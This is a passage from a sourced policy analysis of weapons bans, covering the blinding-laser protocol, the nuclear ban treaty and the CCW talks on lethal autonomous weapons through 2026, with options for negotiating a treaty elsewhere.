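Britain had installed dazzling lasers on warships in the early 1980s, and the United States sent two laser systems to the 1991 Gulf War but did not use them. *Blinding Laser Weapons Must Be Banned Now* (Ratnasabapathy, 1995) describes an American soldier in that war who was looking through a rangefinder when a flash from an Iraqi bunker blinded him in one eye. The ICRC counted him among the first known victims of blinding laser weapons, though the flash alone does not show whether the device was designed to blind.

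Sceptics can say that governments agreed to the ban because they had to give up very little. No army had built its plans around blinding lasers, few officers had used them, and every laser in common military use stayed legal. The failure on landmines supports this view. In the same weeks and under the same rule, the same governments could not agree on a weapon that nearly all of their armies already had.

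But they did give something up. On 5 October, before the conference adopted the protocol, the Pentagon ordered the US Army to stop the Laser Countermeasure System. It could have kept the programme and argued that the device was meant for use against optical equipment. Norinco also appeared to have withdrawn its laser from the market. By mid-1996 Doswald-Beck knew of no evidence that anyone was still developing lasers for use against people, although a secret programme would have been hard to detect without inspections. China accepted the protocol in 1998, Russia in 1999 and the United States in 2009.

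Timing probably mattered as much as the weapon's limited value. If the US Army had bought its rifle-mounted laser a few years earlier, a ban would have meant taking it away from units that had trained with it. The great powers agreed to the laser ban before they depended on the weapon, and on terms that protected the lasers they already used.

### From humanitarian conferences to a UN vote

Nine states have nuclear weapons, and most of their governments regard them as the ultimate guarantee of their security. About thirty allies of the United States also rely on its nuclear weapons for protection. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 commits its members to negotiate on nuclear disarmament but sets no deadline.

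Governments without nuclear weapons had complained for decades about the lack of progress. Some then adopted the landmine campaign's approach and began to discuss what the weapons do to people instead of their role in military strategy. Norway, Mexico and Austria, all core members of the Oslo process on cluster munitions, hosted three conferences on the humanitarian consequences of nuclear weapons. Attendance rose from 127 states in Oslo in March 2013 to 146 in Nayarit, Mexico, in February 2014 and 158 in Vienna that December.

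Doctors, relief agencies and climate scientists gave evidence at the conferences. The Norwegian chair concluded from the first that probably no state or international body could cope with the immediate emergency after a nuclear explosion. The five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) boycotted the first two conferences, but the United States and Britain attended the third, in Vienna. Rosert and Sauer credit the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN) with reviving public interest and the scientific evidence, and with building a broad coalition around them.

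At the end of the Vienna conference, Austria pledged to work to close a "legal gap": treaties banned biological and chemical weapons completely, but no global treaty did the same for nuclear weapons. More than 120 states eventually endorsed the pledge. In 2016 a working group of the UN General Assembly recommended negotiations, and that October the Assembly's disarmament committee approved them by 123 votes to 38, with 16 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and Israel voted against, while China, India and Pakistan abstained. North Korea voted in favour but did not take part in the talks.

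Norway changed its position after a new government took office in late 2013 and the United States urged its NATO allies, before the 2016 vote, to oppose negotiations. Norway voted no and did not attend the talks. It still has not joined the treaty, although Støre, who had started the cluster munition process as foreign minister, became prime minister in 2021. Norway could defy the United States over cluster munitions, which NATO could do without, but not over nuclear weapons, which are central to the alliance's strategy.

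The conference adopted the treaty on 7 July 2017. According to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor, a research project that tracks support for the treaty, 122 states voted in favour, the Netherlands voted against and Singapore abstained. The Netherlands was the only NATO member to take part, and it did so largely because its parliament had insisted.

The treaty forbids members to develop, test, produce, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* explains that members must destroy any nuclear weapons they have and have any belonging to other countries removed from their territory. They must also help victims of nuclear use and testing and clean up contaminated land. The fiftieth ratification came in October 2020, and the treaty entered into force on 22 January 2021.

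### Who has joined

When the nuclear ban treaty's first review conference opened on 30 November 2026, it had 75 parties, and another 26 states had signed but not ratified, according to allAfrica's *Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer* (2026). Together these are slightly more than half of the world's states. Democracy Now!'s *100+ Countries Have Signed Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty* (2026) reports that none of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined, and neither has any NATO member, Japan, South Korea or Australia. The Philippines and Thailand, which are also American allies, have joined, but neither bases its defence on American nuclear weapons.

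South Africa, which presided over the review conference, is the only party that ever built its own nuclear weapons, and it dismantled them more than 25 years before the treaty. So no member has had to give up a warhead under the treaty, whereas many members of the cluster munition treaty had stocks to destroy.

With 75 parties, the treaty has passed Finnemore and Sikkink's one-third threshold, but other states have not followed quickly. The Arms Control Association counted 73 parties in September 2024, so only two more joined in the following two years. Finnemore and Sikkink's other condition was that critical states join, and none has.

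Spain recently came closer to joining the TPNW than any other NATO member. Sumar, the smaller party in the governing coalition, proposed a motion calling on the government to advance accession. Before the vote, ICAN wrote in *Will Spain vote to join the TPNW* that it expected the government to support the motion. The motion failed on 22 September 2026 because the Socialists, the larger governing party, abstained. They said they shared the goal of disarmament but wanted to move together with their NATO allies, as Público's *La abstención del PSOE impide que el Congreso apruebe la propuesta* (2026) reports.

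### Effects in dispute

The Arms Control Association's *The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons At A Glance* says that the treaty will not eliminate any nuclear weapons by itself but can help make them less legitimate. Even supporters do not expect it to remove weapons directly, and they point instead to changes in finance, stigma and help for victims.

They argue that the treaty discourages banks and pension funds from investing in companies that make nuclear weapons. In January 2018, six months after the vote in New York, the large Dutch pension fund ABP announced that it would sell its holdings in such companies. But it dropped tobacco companies at the same time, so the decision was part of a wider change in its investment policy. Divestment also puts limited pressure on these companies, because governments are their main customers.

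The evidence that the treaty has stigmatized nuclear weapons is mixed. In June 2022 its members condemned all nuclear threats. That November the leaders of the G20, a group that includes six nuclear-armed states, called the use or threat of use of nuclear weapons "inadmissible". Supporters attribute the G20's wording to the treaty's influence. Russia's threats during its invasion of Ukraine are at least as good an explanation, since they alarmed governments that had no interest in the treaty.

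Critics doubt that stigma can affect all governments equally. Campaigners can put much more pressure on governments in Madrid or Oslo than on those in Moscow, Beijing or Pyongyang, so a successful campaign might disarm only one side. The United States, Britain and France said on the day of the vote that they never intended to join, and that the treaty was incompatible with the nuclear deterrence that they said had kept the peace in Europe and North Asia. The treaty's members have not softened their position. The declaration they adopted on 4 December 2026 refers to "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence", according to Jiji Press's *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026).

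Victim assistance is the most concrete result, because the members can act on it without the nuclear powers. At the review conference they agreed to set up an international mechanism to help people harmed by nuclear use and testing. They put off creating a trust fund to pay for it, as Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026) reports. The countries that carried out most of the tests remain outside the treaty and have no duty under it to contribute. Australia, where Britain tested bombs, and the Marshall Islands, where the United States did, are also outside the treaty, and Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The status of the TPNW* lists both as undecided.

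The critics have so far been right about arsenals. ICAN's *2025 Nuclear Weapons Spending Reaches $119 billion* estimates that the nine nuclear-armed states spent 19 percent more on these weapons in 2025 than in 2024. These states have more than 12,000 warheads, and the president of the General Assembly told the review conference that the total was likely to grow. The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons expired in February 2026, which left the two countries without binding limits for the first time since 1972.

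The ban treaty did not cause this deterioration. It has been in force for five years, and a norm may need longer to affect governments that have relied on a weapon for decades. But although a majority of states were able to outlaw nuclear weapons without the great powers' consent, there is no sign that any nuclear-armed state has reduced its arsenal as a result.

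## Autonomous weapons in the consensus forum, 2013 to 2026

Campaigners against autonomous weapons first hoped to repeat the blinding laser ban, with a CCW protocol that the great powers would accept before their armies came to depend on these weapons. After thirteen years of talks, the CCW's members have not agreed to negotiate one. Most of them wanted to begin in November 2026, but under the consensus rule they could agree only to "elaborate" an instrument, and they left open whether it will be binding.

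### From a UN report to an expert group

In April 2013 Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who investigated unlawful killings for the UN Human Rights Council, published a report on what he called lethal autonomous robotics. He asked governments to suspend the testing, production and use of these weapons until they agreed on international rules. Heyns granted that robots would not kill out of fear, anger or revenge, and might sometimes protect civilians better than soldiers do. But he doubted that a machine could make the judgements the law requires, such as whether an enemy is trying to surrender. He also worried that nobody would be held responsible for its mistakes, and thought it wrong in principle to let a machine decide to kill.

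The same month, a group of organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in London and called for a complete ban. Its founders included Human Rights Watch, Article 36 and Mines Action Canada, which had all worked on the earlier campaigns.

In November 2013 the CCW's members asked their chair to convene an informal meeting of experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), and they held three such meetings between 2014 and 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In December 2016 they replaced these meetings with a formal Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), open to all members. All these mandates were for discussion only.

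The group's best-known early product is a list of 11 guiding principles, which members endorsed in 2019. Under the principles, humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons, people remain responsible for decisions to use them, and states should check that new weapons are legal. The principles did not require any government to change what it was doing. The United States has cited them as part of the forum's "significant body of work". Supporters of a treaty saw the principles as a starting point.

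After the failed review conference of December 2021, the group had a mandate only to consider "possible measures", and it lost much of its next session to Russia's dispute over the agenda. In November 2023 the members asked the group to draft and agree by consensus on "a set of elements of an instrument", leaving the instrument's legal status open, according to the United Nations. An "instrument" could be a treaty or voluntary guidelines, and the "elements" were only components for one.

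Even so, the Permanent Representation of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62* notes that this was the group's first three-year mandate. The members also told the group to take the existing protocols into account and to finish before the end of 2025 if possible.

### Two tiers and a rolling text

By 2023 most supporters of new rules had given up on banning every autonomous weapon and preferred a two-tier approach. The first tier would prohibit some systems. The second would allow the rest but limit their use, for instance by restricting the types of target, the area and length of the operation, and the number of attacks, and by requiring a person to supervise the weapon and be able to stop it. A ship's gun that automatically shoots down incoming missiles would stay legal on these terms, so governments that already own such guns could support a treaty.

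The supporters disagree about what the first tier should prohibit. In 2022 seven European governments, including France and Germany, proposed to outlaw weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command. Few commanders would want such a weapon, so armies would give up little under the ban. Since 2021 the ICRC has argued for banning both weapons whose behaviour their users cannot adequately predict and autonomous weapons that target people. The second ban would rule out a drone that finds and attacks infantry on its own, which several armies might well want.

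The Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch chaired the expert group from 2024. To avoid a document full of competing proposals, he wrote a single "rolling text" and revised it as the talks went on. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists the first version under 26 November 2024. The December 2025 version, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), describes an autonomous weapon as an integrated combination of weapons and technological components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. It also states that there is no consensus on any part until there is consensus on the whole, so a government could agree to each paragraph and still reject the full text.

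Campaigners had their own complaints about the draft. One part listed measures to prevent harm over a weapon's lifetime, such as legal reviews of new designs, and described them as additional to states' legal obligations. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) objected that many states are already legally required to carry out these reviews, so describing them as additional could make an obligation look optional.

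Support for negotiating on the basis of the rolling text grew quickly. Brazil spoke for 42 countries in September 2025. That November, Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland (2025) submitted a paper for a slightly larger group, which said it was ready to negotiate and expected to settle the remaining differences by the end of the mandate. By 4 September 2026 the total was 76 states, including a majority of the CCW's parties (70 of 128), according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The same organisation, which monitors governments' positions for the campaign, counts 130 states in favour of a binding treaty in general.

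These totals overstate how solid the majority was in the talks. Only 49 countries spoke at the group's session in March 2026, either for themselves or on behalf of others. Of the 26 that spoke most, 13 supported a treaty, 8 did not and 5 had not declared a position. Russia spoke more often than any other country. The 76 states had also endorsed drafts that were under discussion before the group's last week, when the text changed.

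### The September 2026 report

The experts adopted their final report by consensus on Friday 4 September, according to in den Bosch's statement to a preparatory meeting for the review conference (transcript in United Nations, 2026). The fullest account of the report's contents is a Japanese news article, 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026).

The report keeps the rolling text's general description of the weapon. That description excludes attacks in which the person planning or carrying them out chooses the specific target and time, so it does not cover a guided missile fired at a chosen tank. According to the report, armies should operate autonomous weapons under responsible human command and control. They should also limit the types of target and the scale, duration and area of an operation, and be able to switch the weapon off where feasible. Further measures address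 bias in data and AI models, and "automation bias", people's tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. Responsibility for using the weapon cannot pass to the machine.

Much of this resembles the second tier, but the first tier is missing. The ICRC complained in a paper for the review conference that the group had failed to agree on any specific prohibitions or restrictions and had mostly restated general principles of humanitarian law. A ban on unpredictable weapons had broad support but is not in the final text. The wording on human control is also weak. A commander can be responsible for a weapon without understanding how it will choose its targets. Campaigners want a standard of "meaningful human control", which requires that understanding.

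American and Russian delegates seem to have been responsible for many of the cuts. NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026) summarises a *Washington Post* investigation which found that the two delegations had removed provisions on ethics and oversight. The investigation drew on documents and three people familiar with the talks, one of whom called the process "death by a thousand paper cuts". These sources were anonymous, but the ICRC's complaint about the result is consistent with their account.

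Treaty supporters accepted the report anyway and proposed using it as the basis for negotiations. They had an agreed text for the first time, and could try to restore the prohibitions later. But a text without prohibitions would work equally well as a basis for the voluntary guidelines the United States wanted.

### The objections of the military powers

Armed forces have meanwhile used semi-autonomous, AI-assisted weapons in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East, according to Le Poidevin's *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026). *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press report, cites activists who say that drones able to strike independently have been used in a few conflicts, but not yet widely.

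The United States, Russia and Israel argue that existing humanitarian law is enough. Their argument has some merit, because the law applies to any weapon, however it works. If a commander cannot tell whether a weapon will hit soldiers or civilians, using it is already illegal. But governments disagree about how well a commander must understand a weapon, and how closely someone must supervise it, for its use to be lawful. The laser protocol is a useful precedent because governments settled a similar dispute about existing law by writing a specific rule.

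The United States also made a practical case against a treaty in a paper of 4 November 2026. It argued that governments could revise a non-binding instrument as technology and military practice changed, and could apply it without waiting for ratifications. It also said nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. Breaking Defense (2023) had earlier described an American fear that a treaty would hinder legitimate, even life-saving uses of the technology in the countries that obeyed it. The CCW's record gives some support to the worry that treaties are slow to change, since members have amended the protocol on mines only once, in 1996.

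The most interesting American argument is that autonomy may reduce harm to civilians. A machine has no life to protect, so it can hold its fire until its target is clear, and a munition that finds a single vehicle may do less damage than an artillery barrage over the same field. Heyns had conceded as much in 2013. But the argument depends on how the weapon performs in war, and the M-85 submunition had proved much less reliable in Lebanon than armies had promised. If some autonomous weapons do spare civilians, that is a reason to keep those weapons legal, as the second tier would, but a much weaker reason not to ban the unpredictable ones.

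Israel shares most of these views, and its delegates have long argued that autonomy can make attacks more precise. Russia has opposed a binding instrument throughout. In the early years its delegates also objected that the weapons under discussion did not yet exist. Kommersant's *Reuters* (2026) reports that Moscow had not published an official position when the review conference opened, although diplomats expected it to resist.

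China's position is less clear. In 2018 its delegates said they supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. A 2022 Chinese paper distinguished acceptable from unacceptable weapons. It defined an unacceptable weapon as one that is lethal, operates without human involvement at any stage, cannot be stopped once launched, kills indiscriminately, and learns in ways that exceed its makers' expectations. Armies have little reason to buy such a weapon, so China can support a prohibition in principle without giving up any weapon it is likely to want.

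India has criticised autonomous weapons but opposed a treaty on them. In 2023 it voted against the General Assembly's first resolution on the subject, arguing that the CCW was the right forum and that a binding instrument was premature. Indian diplomats have also warned against rules that would widen the technological gap between states. The Non-Aligned Movement, to which India belongs, nevertheless told the 2026 review conference that a binding instrument was urgent.

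Some American allies also prefer to stay in the consensus forum. Japan told the UN in 2024 that it had no intention of developing lethal weapons that work without any human involvement. But it wanted "effective" rules rather than binding ones, and thought they would work only if the states with advanced technology took part. Japan's neighbours include China, Russia and North Korea, so a treaty without those three would restrict Japan but not them.

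The pro-treaty group is large. On 22 October 2026, 50 states, including France, Germany, Italy, Brazil and Mexico but not Britain, called for a strict negotiating mandate, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), which summarises reporting by *The Guardian*. The African members of the CCW also support a binding instrument. The group mainly argues that years of discussion have identified the issues and that governments will resolve what remains only by negotiating. Its members do not all want the same treaty, since the ban the ICRC wants on weapons that target people goes well beyond what France and Germany proposed in 2022.

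### The vote of 29 October

The clearest measure of support came on 29 October 2026, when the General Assembly's disarmament committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, for a resolution calling on the CCW's members to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted no, and China abstained. A year earlier, the General Assembly had considered a draft that asked the CCW's members to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiations".

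Løvold, who works for the pro-treaty group Lex International, fairly presents the vote as evidence of broad support for international controls, but it was not a vote for a treaty. The resolution used the word "instrument", which had left open since 2023 whether the outcome would be binding. If the campaign's own count of 130 pro-treaty states is right, at least 33 of the 163 votes came from governments that had not endorsed a treaty. The resolution also could not oblige the CCW to do anything.

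### What governments proposed for the review conference

Three proposals were in circulation by the time the conference opened in Geneva on Monday 16 November:

| Proposed by | Product | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | Protocol | 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the committee on the mandate | Protocol | 2028 | 15 a year |
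| United States | Non-binding instrument | First version by the end of 2029, report in 2031 | 10 a year |

The seven governments had published their plan by mid-October. It contained no specific prohibitions and left those to the negotiators (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). Austria, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Peru had belonged to the core group on cluster munitions, but this time they were trying to get a treaty inside the CCW.

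Schialer's version, dated 23 October, gave the negotiators an extra year and became the main text for discussion. Stop Killer Robots wanted the one-year deadline and said that a mandate for anything less than a protocol would be "a meaningless waste of resources". Belgium warned that failure to agree on a treaty mandate would weaken confidence in the CCW.

### Five days in Geneva

The day before the conference, Løvold (2026) reported in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* that diplomats expected Russia to object to letting observers, including the European Union, speak. On Monday, before anyone discussed weapons, Russia blocked the agenda, as Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) confirms. The members worked all week without adopting an agenda or rules of procedure.

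A clear majority backed Schialer's proposal early in the week. At the halfway point, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. If all 98 were CCW members, they could have passed the proposal under a two-thirds rule, which would have required at most 86 votes from the 128 parties. Because the forum decides by consensus, they had to keep rewriting it until no party objected.

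Løvold followed the drafting as it happened:

| Time | Text under discussion | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the week | Negotiate a protocol by 2028 | A binding treaty as the goal |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate"; a "protocol" or an "instrument or instruments" | Square brackets around all the operative parts |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" | Mainly codifies existing law, with further rules only "where appropriate" |
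| Friday night | A "protocol", then an instrument "with the presumption of a protocol", then one with "binding and non-binding elements" | The majority gives up the promise of a protocol |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" | Binding force left for later |
| Saturday, 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument | No "negotiate", no "prohibitions and restrictions" |

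The term "framework protocol" puzzled delegates because the CCW is already a framework convention. It was an early sign that the majority would accept almost any name for the result if that kept Russia and the United States on board. Each later concession had the same purpose. By two in the morning, the treaty's supporters had given up the treaty mandate and were defending only a promise to negotiate something that would include prohibitions and restrictions. According to Løvold, Russia objected to both parts of that promise. Its head of delegation reportedly said he had no instructions from Moscow to accept "negotiations" of any kind.

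The three changes of wording differed in importance. In UN usage, "elaborate" can mean drafting a treaty. In 2019 Russia itself sponsored the General Assembly resolution that set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and that committee produced a binding treaty. The loss of "protocol" mattered more, because the CCW makes binding rules on a weapon only through protocols. Without "prohibitions and restrictions", the group also has no instruction to forbid anything. A CCW member's objection to that phrase is odd, since the convention's full title begins "Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions".

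The conference adopted the final version shortly before 5am on Saturday 21 November, after an all-night session, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which draws on *The Guardian*.

### How far the campaigners' account holds up

The hour-by-hour history relies on Løvold, who wants a treaty and wrote that states would now have to pursue one elsewhere. The conference's final document, as 日本時事新聞 describes it, confirms the outcome. It assigns the group to write an instrument but does not use the word "negotiate", and it records that the members failed to adopt their agenda, their rules of procedure or the opening part of a final declaration. It does not name the governments that objected or give their reasons.

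News reports fill part of the gap. Stanciuc (2026), in *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'*, wrote that Russia had blocked formal negotiations. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) attributed the weaker text to opposition from the United States, Russia and Israel. The Associated Press also mentioned Russian obstruction, but as an allegation by the advocacy groups.

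The evidence for Russia's part is therefore strong, but the American part is less clear. Løvold accuses both governments in the headline, yet in the account of the last night only Russia objects to particular words. The United States had argued publicly for a non-binding result and had helped to weaken the text in September. It may not have needed to object again while Russia was doing so. Ebo and Prizeman describe this situation, in which one delegation's veto means others don't have to use theirs.

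The United States got its ten meeting days a year and kept its veto, but it did not get the explicitly non-binding instrument or the five-year mandate it had wanted. Løvold therefore goes a little too far in also concluding that Russia and the United States got what they had sought. The mandate sets out what the future instrument should cover, so describing that instrument as having "no clear content" is also too harsh. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement", though she admitted that the glass was either half full or half empty. António Guterres, the Secretary-General, had wanted negotiations on a binding agreement to start by the end of 2026.

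### The mandate to 2028

The decision requires the expert group to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" without prejudging its nature. The instrument is to set out the principles and requirements of humanitarian law that apply to lethal autonomous weapons, and how states should carry them out. The group must start from the elements in the September report, which the conference formally endorsed.

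The experts will examine three questions: how existing law applies to the weapons, which measures would help states apply it, and whether the law needs codifying and developing further. The third question could lead to new rules, but the group may also conclude that none are needed.

The experts must then recommend, also by consensus, what legal status and form the instrument should have, including whether the members should adopt it as a binding protocol. Russia or the United States can therefore block the text, the recommendation that it be binding, or the members' decision to adopt it.

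The mandate does go further than the 2023 one, which covered only elements of an instrument. The group now has to write the instrument itself, in two years instead of three. It will meet for ten days a year. The 2027 meetings run from 1 to 5 March and from 30 August to 3 September. The UN estimates that ten days of meetings will cost $348,700, and the convention's small support staff will gain one full-time post. The chair will brief the members in November 2027, and the group's report is due at their annual meeting in 2028.

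The ICRC called the result a missed opportunity but said the overwhelming support for negotiations had sent a strong signal. If the members cannot agree on the report in 2028, their next review conference is not until 2031.

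## Whether to negotiate an autonomous weapons treaty elsewhere

After the November 2026 conference ended without a mandate to negotiate, Løvold concluded that states serious about a treaty would have to pursue it elsewhere. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, an American group that campaigns on AI risk, called the result an "empty agreement". But governments that want a treaty could instead stay in the CCW and wait for it to finish its work in 2028, or try to change how it makes decisions.

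### Four routes

| Route | Who can start it | Who can block it | Decision rule | Likely participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the CCW to 2028 | Already under way | Any member | Consensus | CCW members, including the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel |
| Majority voting in the CCW | Any member can propose it | Any member, if the change itself needs consensus | Two thirds, in Rosert's proposal | The same members, unless opponents walk out |
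| UN General Assembly | Any UN member can table a resolution | Half of the votes cast, or just over a third on an "important question" | The Assembly decides; two thirds for the nuclear ban | Most treaty supporters and some sceptics |
| Standalone process | Any government willing to host | Nobody outside it | Participants decide; two thirds in the Ottawa and Oslo processes | States that endorse the aim |

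Continuing in the current forum takes the least extra effort because its expert group will meet anyway. It is also the route most likely to keep the United States and Russia in the talks, but either of them can veto the result.

The General Assembly route needs sponsors and a majority, but not necessarily a champion state. For the nuclear ban, the Assembly brought 132 states together for a week in March 2017, and they finished the treaty in three more weeks that June and July. Human Rights Watch names Austria, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, Nigeria and South Africa as the core group for that treaty. Austria, Brazil, Ireland and Mexico were also among the seven governments that proposed a CCW protocol on autonomous weapons in October 2026.

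Talks under the Assembly would be open to more than 60 UN members that do not belong to the CCW. In *Code and Conflict*, Elizabeth Minor (2025) describes regional conferences on autonomous weapons in Costa Rica, Trinidad and Tobago, the Philippines and Sierra Leone in 2023 and 2024. Many participating states were outside the CCW or had said little in its meetings. Minor, who works for Article 36, also wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people to apply at all times, whereas the CCW covers only armed conflict. A treaty from the Assembly or a standalone process could cover police forces too.

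The Assembly has drawbacks for campaigners. In 2017 the organisers excluded them and the ICRC from the meetings that settled the final text. The Assembly can also require a negotiation to run by consensus, as it did for the Arms Trade Treaty, so the sponsors would need to write a voting rule into their resolution.

Minor points out that the government convening a standalone process controls the starting text. The political scientist Charli Carpenter argues in *A Better Path to a Treaty Banning ‘Killer Robots’* (World Politics Review) that such a process needs a strongly committed government with "deep enough pockets".

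Minor's grouping of governments in 2025 gives a rough idea of which would join talks outside the CCW. India, Israel, Russia and the United States opposed legal regulation and would probably stay away. France, Germany, Britain and Japan broadly accepted the two-tier approach but were wary of any discussion outside the expert group. A large group of governments from every region wanted a treaty and would supply most of the participants. France and Germany have since joined the call for a strict negotiating mandate, but they asked for one within the CCW.

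### Changing how the CCW decides

Before the 2021 review conference, Rosert (2021) warned that treaty supporters would probably negotiate elsewhere if the CCW failed again. Rosert proposed deciding by a two-thirds vote when consensus fails, which, as the IFSH brief points out, would depart less from current practice than a simple majority.

The written rules do not clearly forbid the change. According to the United Nations, a preparatory committee recommended that the president of the 2001 review conference affirm that members "have proceeded on the basis of consensus" and had taken no decisions by vote. The United Nations record of the 2006 conference contains nearly the same statement, just before delegates adopted their rules. Both statements describe past practice and do not oblige members to continue it. Opponents could credibly argue under treaty law that members who follow a practice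 for decades, and keep affirming it, have shown how they interpret the rule.

States could also use Article 8 of the convention, which requires the UN Secretary-General to convene a conference on a proposed new protocol, open to all states, if a majority of members supports the proposal. On paper, then, a single objector cannot prevent the conference. But Article 8 does not set how many states must agree on the text, so states would argue about consensus again at the conference.

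The practical obstacles are larger. A president would have to put the change to a vote over Russian and American objections. In November 2026, Russia kept the conference from adopting any rules of procedure. The expert group's mandate requires consensus until 2028. Some treaty supporters may also want to keep their veto on other subjects.

Even if the reform succeeded, a protocol that members passed by vote would bind only the states that later accepted it. Russia and the United States could ignore it as easily as a treaty negotiated elsewhere. Supporters would gain little more than the use of the CCW's name, staff and meeting rooms after a bitter fight over procedure.

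### Would the supporters win a vote?

The CCW had 128 parties in September 2026, according to The News International's *128 countries agree on framework for global rules on autonomous weapons* (2026). If all of them voted, a two-thirds majority would require 86 votes, and 43 states could block a proposal. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument halfway through the November conference, and Reuters reported about 100.

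Some of the 98 may not be CCW parties, since other states can attend as observers. The supporters would still have their two thirds if up to 12 of the 98 were not parties. In September, 70 of the 76 states that backed the experts' text as a basis for negotiations were parties, according to Automated Decision Research. At the same ratio, about 90 of the 98 would be parties, four more than needed.

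That is a thin margin, because some governments that support a treaty in speeches might not want to outvote the United States. Abstentions could help under the Dublin rule, which counts only votes cast. Twenty abstentions would lower the requirement to 72. But Rosert's proposal would require two thirds of all members to agree, so an abstention would have the same effect as a vote against.

Winning a vote is also easier than getting governments to ratify a treaty. Ratification usually requires parliamentary approval and often new national laws, and it gives defence ministries and allies more time to object. Governments that own none of the weapons may delay ratifying because they have more urgent business.

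In July 2017, 122 states voted for the nuclear ban treaty. It had 68 parties in October 2022 and 75 in November 2026, about 61 percent of the number that voted for it. At the same ratio, 98 votes for an autonomous weapons treaty would mean about 60 parties, and even the campaign's wider count of 130 supportive states would mean only about 80. The earlier bans did better, as the cluster munition treaty now has slightly more parties than the 107 states that took part at Dublin, and the Mine Ban Treaty has about 40 more than the number that signed it in 1997.

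### Whether the CCW can still produce a treaty

The fullest case for leaving the CCW comes from Carpenter and from Human Rights Watch's 2022 report, which Bonnie Docherty led. They argue that the CCW cannot produce a treaty, that most states are ready for one, and that it would be worth having even if the main producers of the weapons did not join.

Human Rights Watch blames the CCW's failure on its members' lack of a common purpose, the consensus rule, the absence of deadlines and attempts to exclude campaigners. It adds that consensus in practice favours powerful states, which can block a proposal without much hesitation, while smaller ones worry about alienating important allies. In 2022 Human Rights Watch expected the forum to produce voluntary commitments at best. Minor predicted in May 2025 that CCW members would not agree to negotiate a binding instrument, and so far they have not.

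The laser protocol is the best counterexample, because the United States dropped its opposition only weeks before that conference opened. But the United States had a military interest in that ban, and no army depended on the weapons yet. It has also opposed a treaty on autonomous weapons under two presidents, Biden in 2021 and Trump in 2026. Russia is fighting a war in which both sides want more autonomy in their drones.

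The forum may still produce something less than a treaty. In *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*, SIPRI researcher Alexander Blanchard reports that some policymakers see the UN talks as one step in a long process. They would value guidance on existing law or a political declaration, because either could influence armies now and prepare the way for binding rules. Blanchard thinks the choice between a treaty and failure is too narrow. A government that shares this view has good reason to stay until 2028, much more than one that insists on binding prohibitions.

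### Whether the majority is ready

Most governments in the talks want a binding instrument, but they would not necessarily negotiate one elsewhere. In September 2025, Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries that they were ready for negotiations "within the CCW". According to Løvold, about a dozen states at the November 2026 conference supported the more ambitious plan to finish a protocol in one year. A dozen governments could form a core group, but that is far fewer than 98.

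Several governments also told Human Rights Watch privately in 2022 that they feared starting a rival process would make them look as if they had acted in bad faith. Human Rights Watch replied that the goal matters more than the forum, and that the 2019 guiding principles call the CCW "an appropriate framework", which implies there could be others. This reading is correct, but it is unlikely to reassure a government worried about its relations with Washington. The failure in November probably helps more, because treaty supporters can now say they tried the CCW first.

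The supporters also disagree about what to negotiate. Blanchard finds that they differ over how restrictive the rules should be and whether they should cover human rights and security as well as humanitarian harm. Official statements tend to hide these differences, so governments may misjudge how much they agree. The hardest issue is probably weapons that target people. The Austrian chair's summary of a 2024 conference in Vienna, endorsed by forty states, called this a pressing ethical issue, but Minor notes that the CCW's experts have not discussed it in detail.

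States can start a process before they agree on its content, as the deliberately ambiguous Oslo Declaration of 2007 showed. A declaration on autonomous weapons could promise meaningful human control and leave the question of human targets for later. The organisers would still have to settle that question before the last conference, and some initial supporters might then drop out.

### A treaty without the main producers

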